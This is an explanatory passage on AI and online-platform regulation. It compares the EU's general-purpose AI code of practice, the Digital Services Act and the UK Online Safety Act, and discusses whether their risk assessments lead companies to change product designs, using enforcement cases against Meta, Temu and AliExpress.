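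The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the model rather than the service. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Under its safety and security chapter, they agree to consider a model's *affordances* as a source of risk, such as the tools it can use, how much human oversight it has, how the company releases it and how many people use it.

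The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses "affordances" in a sense close to Gibson's, since the same model permits different things when it can send emails or post to a social network. But the chapter's examples concern the model's general circumstances, so a developer would have to think of features such as personas and lorebooks without its help. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. xAI signed the chapter in 2025, months before people used Grok to digitally undress strangers in photos.

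| Rule | Whom it binds | When the work is due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Every year, and before functions likely to have a critical impact | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, sections 9 and 11 | Services of any size where users can encounter one another's content | Before any significant change | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
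| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most powerful models that sign it | Before a model's release, with later updates | None for the code itself, but €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's duties |

The UK's trigger is probably the most useful for a persona feature, because a company can argue that a new voice won't have a critical impact on society but will find it harder to deny that it has significantly changed its product.

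### Whether assessments change designs

Critics argue that these assessments mostly produce documents. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, published by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, summarises one member's review of the DSA reports from 2023 to 2025. The member found five major gaps and judged the reports unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Chapman thinks the system falls far short of its potential because companies list their policies without setting clear standards and measurements for each risk.

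A recent case against Meta supports the critics. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but the Commission found that the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. The finding is preliminary and Meta can still contest it, but if it stands, it shows that Meta kept reporting the same problem without doing enough about it.

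Other companies did revise their 2026 reports. Scott and Jahangir note that Google added risks involving people who use AI to think about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime. These additions are welcome, but they don't show that either company changed a feature because of the risks. Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub still refused to introduce site-wide age verification.

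Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, is more hopeful because the Commission has begun to judge the quality of the assessments. It fined the online marketplace Temu after finding that the company had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. Sarah K writes for CCDH, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the Temu decision shows that a company risks a fine if it submits a generic assessment.

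Fines may not be enough to make a company change a design. In July, the Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks of illegal products. Meta's revenue is about that much per day. An order to change or withdraw a feature affects the product directly, as the threat of suspension did with TikTok Lite.

The public record probably makes assessments look less useful than they are. If a team drops a dangerous feature after assessing it, there is no scandal and perhaps nothing in the published report. The companies know how often this happens, but outsiders can't tell an assessment that worked from one that changed nothing. The Commission could ask each company to list the functions it assessed before release, when it assessed them, and what it changed as a result. The public version could omit confidential details. If a list showed many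 launches and no changes, it would strongly support the critics.
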